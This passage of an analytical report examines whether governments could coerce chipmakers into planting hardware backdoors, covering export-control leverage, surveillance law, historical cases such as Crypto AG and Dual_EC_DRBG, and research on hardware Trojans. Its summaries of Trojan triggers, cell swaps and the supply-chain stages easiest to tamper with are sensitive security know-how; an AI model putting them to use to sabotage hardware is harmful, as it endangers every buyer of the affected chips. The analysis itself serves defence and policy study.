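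If Bloomberg's sources are right, the world's leading chipmakers depend on machines that ASML can turn off. The Dutch government could then try to make ASML stop fabs in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Any government that hoped to hold a leading-edge fab hostage would also have less leverage, since the fab would be worth little without ASML's cooperation.

### Market access: Nvidia's sales to China

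Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factories. The United States can still stop its sales to China by blocking exports, and China can stop them by barring its companies from importing the chips.

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier American limits. The administration later reversed the ban, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). It is unclear whether Nvidia would have paid. Its top lawyer, Tim Teter, told Congress he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the charge (News Made Clear, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales*).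 The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which supports his objection.

Nvidia accepted a larger charge on the H200, a more powerful chip. President Trump asked for 50 percent of the proceeds but settled on 25 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested 15. Cameron reported that Huang told lawmakers the chance to compete in China was "a big gift". Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. The company was better off keeping three-quarters of its revenue there than selling nothing. Huang added that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same share for its newer Blackwell chips.

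By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, they would bring in $14.5 billion, of which the US government would take about $3.6 billion. But very few have arrived. In July an American official said a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

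China let in the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Chinese officials approve these imports case by case, and most of the chips each company may buy must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By then, Chinese chips had taken over much of the country's market. Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

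Nvidia had thus agreed to give up a quarter of its revenue for permission that China could make almost worthless. Still, the American government got a company with no fabs to accept a charge of doubtful legality just by controlling its export licences. Some members of Congress want to use the same power to change the chips themselves, for example by requiring the location checks in the Chip Security Act.

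### Subsidy and ownership: the American stake in Intel

Intel needed public money because fabs are so expensive. By August 2025 it was still losing money on its plan to catch up with TSMC, and the US government had yet to pay it $8.9 billion in awarded grants. Of this, $5.7 billion was from the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion was from the Secure Enclave programme for military chips.

Early that month Trump called on Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August. Intel soon received a proposal that the government release the grants in return for about 10 percent of the company. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to internal notes that emerged in a lawsuit. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*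 that Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he couldn't predict the consequences. Shapiro also urged Intel to think about how much a friendly administration could help it, for instance in winning orders.

The board's minutes describe the original terms as unattractive. Two days later the directors approved a deal. Intel announced on 22 August that the government would receive 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake. Including $2.2 billion Intel had already received, public support totaled $11.1 billion.

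On paper, the government's stake in Intel gives it very little control. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it has to vote with the board on most matters. The most restrictive term is a warrant that discourages Intel from selling its fabs. It lets the government buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, only if Intel's holding in its foundry business falls below 51 percent.

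Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued over the deal in April 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). Paisner alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion", as Stan reported. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A hearing is due on 10 December 2026. The government still holds its stake.

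Even by Intel's account, the government got shares in return for money it had already awarded. Its leverage came more from Intel's unfinished fabs than from its finished ones, because Intel needed cash, customers and official goodwill to complete an expansion costing more than $100 billion.

Several governments own stakes in chipmakers. The Taiwanese state owns about 6 percent of TSMC, Abu Dhabi's government controls GlobalFoundries, and SMIC has several Chinese state investors. The Intel deal was unusual because of the threat that came before it.

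### Why governments cannot push as hard as they like

The United States could not easily have carried out its worst threats against Intel. It had spent years trying to bring leading-edge chipmaking back to the country, and Intel was the only American company that both developed and manufactured such chips domestically. Ruining Intel would have left the United States dependent on TSMC. Intel's directors may have understood this, but they could not wait as long as the government could.

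Companies can also make governments compete for them. Eden and colleagues describe a general move from "red tape" to "red carpet", as countries and cities bid for new plants in what researchers call locational tournaments. To attract TSMC's plants, the United States awarded the company $6.6 billion for Arizona, Germany approved €5 billion for a joint venture in Dresden, and Japan is helping to pay for fabs in Kumamoto. Even companies with deep local roots can win concessions. In March 2024, after ASML hinted that it might expand outside the Netherlands, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion to improve housing, transport and education around its headquarters.

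Allies can protect a company that has already sunk its money. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built up support inside Chile and abroad, while Anaconda, another American company, had no such allies in Chile and received nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a new energy policy by moving their rigs out, cancelling investments and getting the US government to intervene. ASML also has allies, as its own government and the European Commission are both lobbying against the MATCH Act on its behalf. A fabless designer in a small country could expect much less help.

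Commentators have called Taiwan's fabs a "silicon shield" since around 2000. The theory is that China will not attack an island whose chips its own factories need, and that the United States will defend the island because it needs the chips too. China bought more than $100 billion worth of Taiwanese chips in 2021, and an American government study estimated that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could cost the world economy $2.5 trillion. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's fabs "not operable", because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

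It is unclear how well the shield works. Matthew Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, argues that China's leaders do not weigh such losses the way people in democracies expect. American policy has also weakened the shield. Export controls stop China from buying TSMC's best AI chips, so it has less to lose, and TSMC's new fabs in Arizona will make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. But if Taiwan's leaders believe in the shield, they have a strong reason not to abuse their power over TSMC, because the shield protects the island only as long as foreign customers want to buy chips there.

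Heavy use of leverage also encourages its targets to look for substitutes. ASML has criticized the MATCH Act on these grounds, warning that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking machines. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is evidence for it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and the government's target for that was 2028. The H200's poor reception in China is also consistent with a search for substitutes.

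Other countries can retaliate while they wait for substitutes. Farrell argues in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States alone exploited chokepoints for more than two decades and now has to defend itself against rivals that have found their own. The best-known example is China's restrictions on rare earths. China announced much wider restrictions in October 2025, and within a month it and the United States had agreed to a truce in which each suspended some controls. Leverage from a chokepoint can erode slowly as buyers develop alternatives, but a rival with its own chokepoint can cancel it out quickly.

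### Whether cheaper fabs would weaken governments' hold

If engineers could build a leading-edge fab for a tenth of today's price, Intel would be much more independent, because it could pay for its expansion without $11.1 billion of public money. Host governments would also have less leverage over a fab's owner. If every figure in the earlier example shrank in proportion, the most a government could extract from the owner would fall from $14 billion to $1.4 billion.

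The other disputes would hardly change. China could still have stopped Nexperia's exports, since that case involved cheap parts and customers who could not switch suppliers in time. ASML would still be the only source of EUV machines, and many more fabs would probably rely on it. The foreign direct product rule would still cover any fab with American machines. ASML and the American equipment makers owe their positions to patents, designs and practical knowledge that competitors have not reproduced. Nvidia's position also depends on its designs, but it accepted a 25 percent charge because of the size of the Chinese market.

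Premise 2 is therefore right that governments have leverage over chipmakers, but the reason it gives covers only some cases. Governments would keep much of that leverage even if fabs were cheap and numerous. This strengthens the argument in one way, because AMD and Nvidia are exposed to government pressure even though they have no fabs to lose.

Leverage also varies widely between governments. The United States can use all four sources, and China has territory, rare earths, subsidies and an enormous market. The Netherlands hosts the world's most important equipment maker, yet it suspended its Nexperia order after seven weeks and is now struggling to keep control of its export policy. Most governments host no advanced fab, major designer or indispensable supplier. Their markets are also too small for a chipmaker to fear losing, so they have little more influence over what goes into the chips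 they buy than a private buyer does.

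## Whether a government that can cut off supply can also compel a backdoor

None of the public disputes over Nexperia, ASML, Nvidia and Intel involved a secret change to a chip. Premise 3 is that governments could use the same power over chipmakers to get such a change. People who worry about concentrated chip production often assume this.

### Why tampering is harder than cutting off supply

In 2020, the United States government only had to publish a rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. No engineer had to redesign anything, and the government intended Huawei to know about the cutoff.

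A backdoor, by contrast, is useful only while its targets don't know about it. The engineers who add it have to hide it from the colleagues who review and test the design, and it has to stay secret for as long as the chip is in use, which can be decades in a power station or a fighter aircraft.

Suppose each person who knows about a backdoor has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it each year, through a leak, a defection or carelessness. The backdoor then has a 61 percent chance of staying secret for ten years if ten people know about it, but only an 8 percent chance if fifty do. These figures are only illustrative, because real leaks are not independent and intelligence agencies vet the people they work with. But they show why an agency would want very few people at the company to know. An export ban doesn't depend on secrecy, so thousands of customs officers can enforce it without weakening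 it.

Cutting off a country's chip supply can also make it harder to spy on that country through the chips. Once TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, a backdoor in TSMC's newest chips could no longer reach Huawei's new phones through those sales. A government that wants to use its leverage to gain access through a backdoor would have to threaten the chipmaker, for instance by withholding machines or grants, while letting the chipmaker's customers keep buying.

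That threat would have to stay secret too, but pressure on a large public company is recorded in minutes, emails and notes. The Commerce Department's private warnings to Intel in August 2025 became public because a shareholder sued. A classified order would be easier to keep secret, since the US government can ask a court to keep state secrets out of a lawsuit.

The target also has to justify the risk of discovery. A backdoor in every Intel processor would be very valuable, but if it were discovered, Intel would lose foreign customers and the government would lose a source of intelligence. An agency that wants to read one ministry's email can usually exploit an ordinary software flaw instead.

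### What American law allows

A government may not need leverage over a company if its laws let it order the company to help. It is less clear whether it can order a change to a chip.

National security letters are the best-known secret orders in the United States. The FBI issues them without a judge's approval, mainly to phone companies, internet providers and financial institutions. The recipient must hand over customer records, such as names, addresses and billing data. The FBI can forbid the recipient to tell anyone, although the recipient can challenge the ban in court. The FBI cannot use a letter to obtain the contents of messages or to make a company add a circuit to a processor.

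Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to compel American communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. In a case before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2023), the government had ordered a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection. Providers must also help in a way that protects the secrecy of the operation.

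In 2017 Senator Ron Wyden asked whether the government had ever used this power against encryption. According to Techdirt's *Intelligence Director Says Gov't Can Demand Encryption Backdoors*, the answers implied that officials could ask a company for technical help first and go to the court only if it refused. Officials said they had never needed such a court order, but Gizmodo's *The US Claims It Doesn't Need a Court Order* reported that they declined to say whether they had ever asked a company to add a backdoor.

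emptywheel's *Circumventing Encryption Is Different than Weakening or Altering It* (2017) found another gap in the answers. Wyden had asked about circumventing or weakening encryption, and officials replied only about altering it. A company might also have agreed to a request without any order.

Chip designers probably fall outside Section 702 if they only sell chips, because the law covers communications providers. The surveillance court ruled in 2022 that one service of an unnamed company did not qualify, and appeal judges agreed in 2023, according to emptywheel's *FISC Rules That [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023).

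Congress then widened the definition in 2024 to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified that the government can now compel "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. A data centre operator clearly has access to such equipment. AMD ordinarily has no access to a processor after selling it, but a chipmaker that also managed customers' machines remotely might qualify.

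Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but companies still have to obey existing orders. The court approved a year of collection in March, so the obligation should last until about 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law in the annual defence bill.

An American court has also tried to make a company weaken its own product. In February 2016 a judge used the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the Justice Department dropped the case a month later after somebody else unlocked the phone. No higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

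The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires phone companies to make their networks tappable and equipment makers to supply the necessary features. But the requirement is public, and the law bars police from dictating a specific design.

### What British and Chinese law allow

In Britain, the Home Secretary can, with a senior judge's approval, give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help with warrants. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 253* (2016), the notice can impose duties relating to "apparatus owned or operated" by the operator, or to the removal of encryption it has applied.

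The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 255* (2016) automatically forbids a company that receives a notice, and its staff, from disclosing even the existence of the notice without permission. The company has to comply, and the notice lasts two years unless the government renews it. The government can give a notice to a company abroad, but can enforce it there only in connection with interception or communications records, not hacking.

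The definition of an operator is very broad. According to the government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), it can include a hotel that offers guests internet access or an online marketplace with a messaging service. But a company that only designs or makes chips would be hard to fit within that definition, because it provides no communications service and does not own or operate the processor in a customer's laptop.

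Apple is a less obvious case because it runs messaging and storage services and also designs its own phone chips, which help secure the encryption keys. A notice to remove protection that Apple had applied might therefore affect hardware, although a software change would nearly always be easier. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* argues that a notice could require an operator to send false security updates. British law is therefore a more plausible route to a backdoor in firmware than in silicon.

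China's National Intelligence Law has the broadest wording of the three countries' laws. Since 2017, intelligence agencies have been able to require any organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", as Du and Yu (2020) summarise it. The law also obliges people to keep secret any intelligence work they learn about. Its general wording does not exclude an order to SMIC to alter a chip.

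Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended", but lawyers for Huawei argued in a 2018 statement to American regulators that Chinese law gives officials no power to order backdoors in telecoms equipment. The law's exact text may matter less than they suggest. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, part of the law wrote down what agencies already did. A Chinese company would also have little hope of defeating an order for a backdoor in court.

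Foreign companies with staff in China also have reason to worry. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to assist intelligence work. An agency could then approach a few engineers without telling their employer, which would limit how many people knew.

### Whether Intel and AMD received secret orders

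Peterson and colleagues consider it "possible, indeed likely" that the National Security Agency (NSA) had already sent letters to Intel and AMD requiring trapdoors. As evidence, they cite national security letters that demanded user data from software companies.

This is weak support. The FBI, not the NSA, sends such letters to communications companies, and it can use them only to demand records, not to make a company redesign a processor. The NSA would have needed another legal basis or the companies' voluntary help.

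In March 2014, IBM denied having any such arrangement. *A letter to our clients about government access to data* stated that IBM "does not put 'backdoors' in its products" for the NSA or any other agency. IBM promised only to challenge some orders, such as a ban on telling a business client about a demand for its data, and said it would go on complying with local laws. Peterson and colleagues mistook this for a promise to disobey secret letters, which they doubted because the penalties would be severe.

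According to Time, the letter came from Robert Weber, IBM's general counsel, so its wording was probably careful. It covers IBM's own products in the present tense and is not evidence about Intel or AMD. IBM also wanted to reassure foreign customers after a year of revelations about American surveillance.

Still, the denial has some value as evidence. A company under a secrecy order can usually decline to comment, and IBM would have taken a considerable legal and commercial risk by lying. Silence is harder to interpret, because a company may refuse to comment even when it has received no order. Google at first refused to tell Wyden whether it had received a British notice like Apple's, then confirmed that it had not, according to Thubron's *Google says it never received a UK demand for encryption backdoor*.

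Peterson and colleagues could have used better evidence. In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described the Sigint Enabling Project, on which the NSA spent about $250 million a year to influence the design of commercial products. The New York Times reported that, through the project, the NSA had found ways into some encryption chips, either with chipmakers' help or by exploiting existing flaws. A person familiar with the request also told the newspaper that an American manufacturer had agreed to put a backdoor in computer hardware ordered by a foreign target.

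Jacob Appelbaum, a researcher who had worked on the Snowden documents, wrote in a 2022 doctoral thesis that the documents listed Cavium, a Californian processor designer with no fabs, as successfully "enabled". Marvell, which had bought Cavium in 2018, replied that it does not build backdoors for any government. "Enabled" could also mean that the NSA had found a flaw without Cavium's knowledge.

The documents make it quite believable that some American hardware companies helped the NSA. They do not show that Intel or AMD did, or that anyone forced a chipmaker to, so "likely" is too strong a word for the claim that those two companies received secret orders.

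### How governments have actually obtained backdoors

In the longest-running known case, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for about $5.75 million in 1970. More than 120 countries used its machines over the years. American and German codebreakers helped rig many of the machines so that the two agencies could read the messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020.

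Most of Crypto AG's employees never knew who really owned the company. In 1977 it fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had fixed weaknesses in machines in Syria. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Bühler knew nothing of the operation, but afterwards he spoke publicly about his suspicions. The ownership stayed officially secret for almost three more decades.

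In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an NSA-designed chip that would encrypt phone calls while giving the government a way to decrypt them. Each chip had a permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the phone sent the chip's serial number and the call's temporary key, which was encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority could read the serial number, use it to obtain both halves of the permanent key, and decrypt the call.

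Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in 1994. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, usually in under an hour, and then make a call that police could not decrypt.

Clipper's manufacture involved no known coercion. VLSI Technology made the chips under contract, and another contractor, Mykotronx, programmed them. The government persuaded AT&T to use Clipper in a secure phone and ordered thousands of the phones itself. Few other customers wanted them, and the project had ended by 1996.

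In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method from the NSA for generating the random numbers that computers need to make encryption keys. It uses points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working out the number from the result is practically impossible.

The standard fixed two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of *s*Q, then uses the x-coordinate of *s*P as its next secret number. Whoever chose the points could have arranged to know a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person could reconstruct *s*Q from the output and multiply it by *d*:

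*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The result gives the generator's next secret number, and therefore everything it will produce afterwards. The generator leaves 16 bits of each x-coordinate out of its output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *d*, though the Snowden documents strongly suggested that it had planted the weakness. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied intentionally weakening anything. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014.

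People other than whoever created the weakness could also exploit it. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used the method in its firewalls with its own value for Q. In 2012 intruders secretly replaced that value in Juniper's code, apparently to decrypt the traffic. Juniper did not disclose the tampering until 2015.

The NSA has also altered equipment in transit, without involving the manufacturer. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document from June 2010 that described how staff intercepted servers and routers bound for customers. They took the packages to a secret site, installed surveillance devices or software, resealed the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco denied any involvement, and its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama. Only the targeted customers received altered machines,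 so tests on other Cisco equipment would not have revealed the tampering.

**Britain's order to Apple.** The best-documented legal order concerns Advanced Data Protection, an Apple feature that keeps the encryption keys for online storage on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the data. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that month and began a legal challenge.

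The government asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple started another in July 2026, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). American legislators told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general about the matter but not Congress.

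On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a full hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The government maintains that the notice only requires Apple to keep its existing ability to help investigators (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

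Apple appears to have complied by publicly removing a security feature, which alerted its British customers. A secret order therefore does not guarantee a secret backdoor, at least when the company can comply another way.

In a disputed October 2018 story, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had got tiny spy chips added to server circuit boards for Supermicro, an American company. Bloomberg said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon. Its anonymous sources said the agents first offered bribes to managers at factories in China and, if that failed, threatened inspections that could close the plants.

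Bloomberg's story, if true, would be the closest match to premise 3, since officials would have used their power over a factory to have hardware altered. But Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied it, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside investigation for Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but nobody has publicly shown one of the alleged chips. Even if Bloomberg is right, the factories assembled circuit boards, which is far cheaper than making chips.

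| Case | Dates | Means | What the backdoor was in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 1970–2018 | Ownership | Cipher machines |
| Clipper | 1993–96 | Public standard and government orders | A chip |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006–14 | Standard and reported payment | Mostly software |
| Interception in transit | By 2010 | Interception | Servers and network equipment |
| Britain's order to Apple | Since 2025 | Legal order | Online storage, if Apple had built it |
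| Supermicro (disputed) | By 2015 | Alleged bribes and threats | Circuit boards |

No government in the confirmed cases used leverage over a fab. The successful secret operations also did not depend on many engineers keeping quiet. The CIA could choose Crypto AG's managers because it owned the company. Programmers who followed the NIST standard did not need to know of any weakness in it, and Cisco did not need to know that its packages had been opened in transit.

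### Whether secrecy explains the lack of evidence

Someone who believes premise 3 can reply that successful coercion would leave no public record, so the known cases are a biased sample, mostly of attempts that failed or leaked. Crypto AG makes this reply hard to dismiss. Governments secretly owned this major maker of cipher machines, but a historian writing in 1980 could easily have concluded that no government owned such a company.

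How much the lack of evidence should count against coercion depends on how likely the secret was to come out. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government has coerced a chipmaker in this way. If the secret had an 80 percent chance of staying hidden until now, the lack of evidence lowers the estimate only to about 44 percent. If it had a 30 percent chance, the estimate falls to about 23 percent. The lack of evidence makes coercion less likely in both cases, and the initial 50 percent would still need a justification.

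The Snowden documents partly correct for the bias because they cover many NSA programmes, including ones that were working well. The published ones describe payments, interception and cooperation by companies, but no threat to a chipmaker's supply or fabs. That counts somewhat against premise 3 for the United States before 2013. But journalists published only a small part of the archive, and the NSA restricted the names of its corporate partners more tightly than most of its secrets. No comparable leak has revealed how Chinese agencies deal with SMIC, or what Taiwanese officials may have asked of TSMC.

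Premise 3 is therefore possible but unproven, and for most purposes a government has easier ways to get a backdoor. This does not make buyers much safer. A backdoor is about as harmful to a German hospital whether a foreign agency paid for it or got it by threatening a fab, and cheaper fabs would not stop an agency from buying a supplier or intercepting a shipment.

Concentration could still make a secret easier to keep. An agency would need helpers at three companies to tamper with processors from AMD, Apple and Nvidia separately. TSMC makes chips for all three, so a few well-placed engineers there might be enough, provided they could usefully alter a design that somebody else had finished.

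## Where in a chip's production a backdoor can be put

TSMC's engineers receive AMD's processor as a finished layout, a file of shapes for each layer of the chip with little explanation of what the circuits do. AMD's engineers know what every part is for, and the people who write the processor's firmware can change how it behaves after a customer has bought it. Someone in any of these jobs could in principle plant a backdoor, but they would need different knowledge and accomplices, and only TSMC's engineers work in an expensive factory.

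### Triggers and payloads

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. Some triggers need several signals inside the chip to take particular values at the same moment, while others need a series of events over time (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026, *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*). The payload might leak an encryption key, give an ordinary program full control of the machine, or act as a kill switch by stopping the chip altogether.

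A good trigger hides the Trojan from testing. Suppose a Trojan activates when the processor handles one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion random ones every second for a year would have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding the right one. The attacker knows the number and can activate the Trojan in one attempt, perhaps by putting the number in a web page that the target will open.

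An elaborate trigger needs more circuitry, which an inspector is more likely to see or to detect from the chip's power consumption. A Trojan without a trigger can be tiny, but its effects may show up in ordinary tests. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the main trade-off for anyone designing a Trojan.

### Who could do it at each stage

The table follows a chip from its first design files to the customer. The last column lists the governments with the most direct authority over the people involved, judging by where the main companies operate.

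| Stage | Who would have to cooperate | What they would need to know | Buyers affected | Governments best placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | A few engineers at the block's vendor | Their own block | Buyers of every chip containing the block | Britain (Arm), United States (Synopsys, Cadence) |
| Designer's own circuit | A few engineers at the designer or its layout contractor | Part of the design, which they already know | Everyone who buys the chip | United States (AMD, Apple, Intel, Nvidia), China (Huawei) |
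| Design software | Programmers at the software company | How to recognise a target in designs they have not seen | Potentially buyers of most new chips | United States, Germany (Siemens) |
| Standard-cell library | Library engineers, probably with help in the fab | How the customer will use each cell | Buyers of chips made with that library | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| Masks and fabrication | One or a few people with access to layout files | Enough to find one target circuit | Everyone who buys the chip, or part of a batch | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
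| Packaging | Plant staff and someone to supply the altered part | The chip's external connections | Buyers supplied by that plant | Taiwan, China, Malaysia |
| Firmware | Its authors and whoever controls the signing key | How the firmware works | Every owner who installs it, or a chosen few | United States (AMD, Intel), Taiwan (circuit board makers) |
| Delivery | Couriers, customs officers or warehouse staff | The model and the buyer's address | Chosen buyers only | Any country on the route |

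A backdoor in a licensed block can spread furthest for the least effort. If Arm's engineers altered a popular processor core, the change would turn up in chips from many competing designers. A buyer who chose two brands for safety could get the same backdoor twice. This is a common-mode compromise, in which one act of tampering affects several apparently independent products through a shared supplier.

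Engineers at the company that designs a chip know it better than anyone else, but they still have to get a backdoor past colleagues who review and test the design. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of Trojans in sensors, points out that a reviewer with an independent, correct copy of the design could find the change by comparison. If the company itself is the attacker, no such copy exists, because the company also controls the original.

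Many designers also hire contractors to place the parts on the chip and wire them together. Yang and colleagues consider tampering easier at this stage than in the fab, because the contractor has more information and can still rearrange the layout.

Compromised design software could put a backdoor in even more chips than a compromised licensed block could. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a compiler, the program that turns source code into a working program, could secretly add a backdoor to other software. Chip design software could similarly add one to a circuit. However, its programmers do not see customers' designs in advance, and a cautious customer can check the result with a competitor's tool. The United States has the most authority over this software. In May 2025 it told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling design software to China, and all three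 restricted sales until it lifted the order in July.

### What researchers have shown a foundry can do

Most research on hardware Trojans concerns the foundry. According to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), government officials had identified untrusted foundries as the most significant weakness in the chip supply chain. *T-TER* (2019) traces this weakness to the cost of leading-edge fabs, which is also the starting point of premise 1.

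Becker (2013) presented a Trojan that a fab inserts by changing the implanted impurities, called dopants, in a few transistors. This can alter what a circuit does without adding or moving any wires or transistors, so the chip looks right under an optical microscope. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) applied the method to a circuit derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. A weakened generator could make encryption keys guessable. They noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. A dopant-level Trojan is hard to give a complicated trigger because it can use only the circuits already on the chip.

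In 2016, Yang and colleagues built a hardware Trojan called A2. They manufactured a small open-source processor, the OR1200, in a 65 nm process and hid a tiny circuit in an empty spot on the chip. The circuit collected a little charge whenever a normally inactive wire switched. With ordinary programs the charge leaked away, but a program written for the purpose could switch the wire often enough for the charge to build up and trigger the circuit, which then gave that program full control of the processor.

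Yang and colleagues' Trojan took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip. It worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and none of five ordinary test programs set it off. They expected a similar attack to be even easier to hide in an Intel or AMD processor, which has more circuitry, but they did not try one.

In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) found that one person with a finished layout and standard design software could add a Trojan to an encryption circuit in a little over an hour. The attacker had to recognise the encryption circuit, which has a regular structure, but did not have to understand the rest of the chip. Perez and Pagliarini had a 65 nm test chip made with four altered encryption circuits, and the attack worked in every sample. The Trojan leaks the key through small changes in the chip's power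 consumption, which somebody has to measure to read the key. That might suit a stolen bank card, but it would be much less useful against a server in a guarded data centre.

Three studies from 2026 are about standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers use to build most digital chips. A cell might reverse a signal or store a single bit. The foundry, or a company it licenses, supplies a library of several hundred types, and a large chip contains millions of copies of them.

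In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues investigated whether someone could swap one cell for another without an inspector seeing the difference. They used electron microscope images of four chips, made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. For every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, they scored how closely the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections between layers, matched. If 12 of the 16 vias in two cells match, for example, the pair scores 0.75.

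The average pair scored 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm library. Five pairs in the 28 nm library had a perfect score of 1, as did one pair in each of the 90 and 40 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. Most of the look-alikes did exactly opposite things, which helps an attacker who wants to reverse a result.

Dorschel and colleagues then laid out Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V processor, and swapped three cells in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version. The swaps made the processor's check of a program's permissions always pass. They simulated these chips but did not manufacture them. One person with access to the layout files could make the swap, either inside the foundry or by intercepting the files on their way there.

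This Trojan had no trigger, so anyone who tested whether a program could read forbidden memory would discover it. A version with a trigger would need many more swaps. As a precaution against the Trojan, Dorschel and colleagues kept the look-alike cells out of the 28 nm design, which made the chip only 0.013 percent larger.

*LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) considers a foundry that puts a cell with a dormant Trojan in the library before the customer receives it. The designer unknowingly uses the cell, and when the foundry makes the chip, it replaces some copies of the cell with versions in which the Trojan is active. Checking the chip's power and speed against the library's figures does little to help the designer, because the foundry supplied those figures too.

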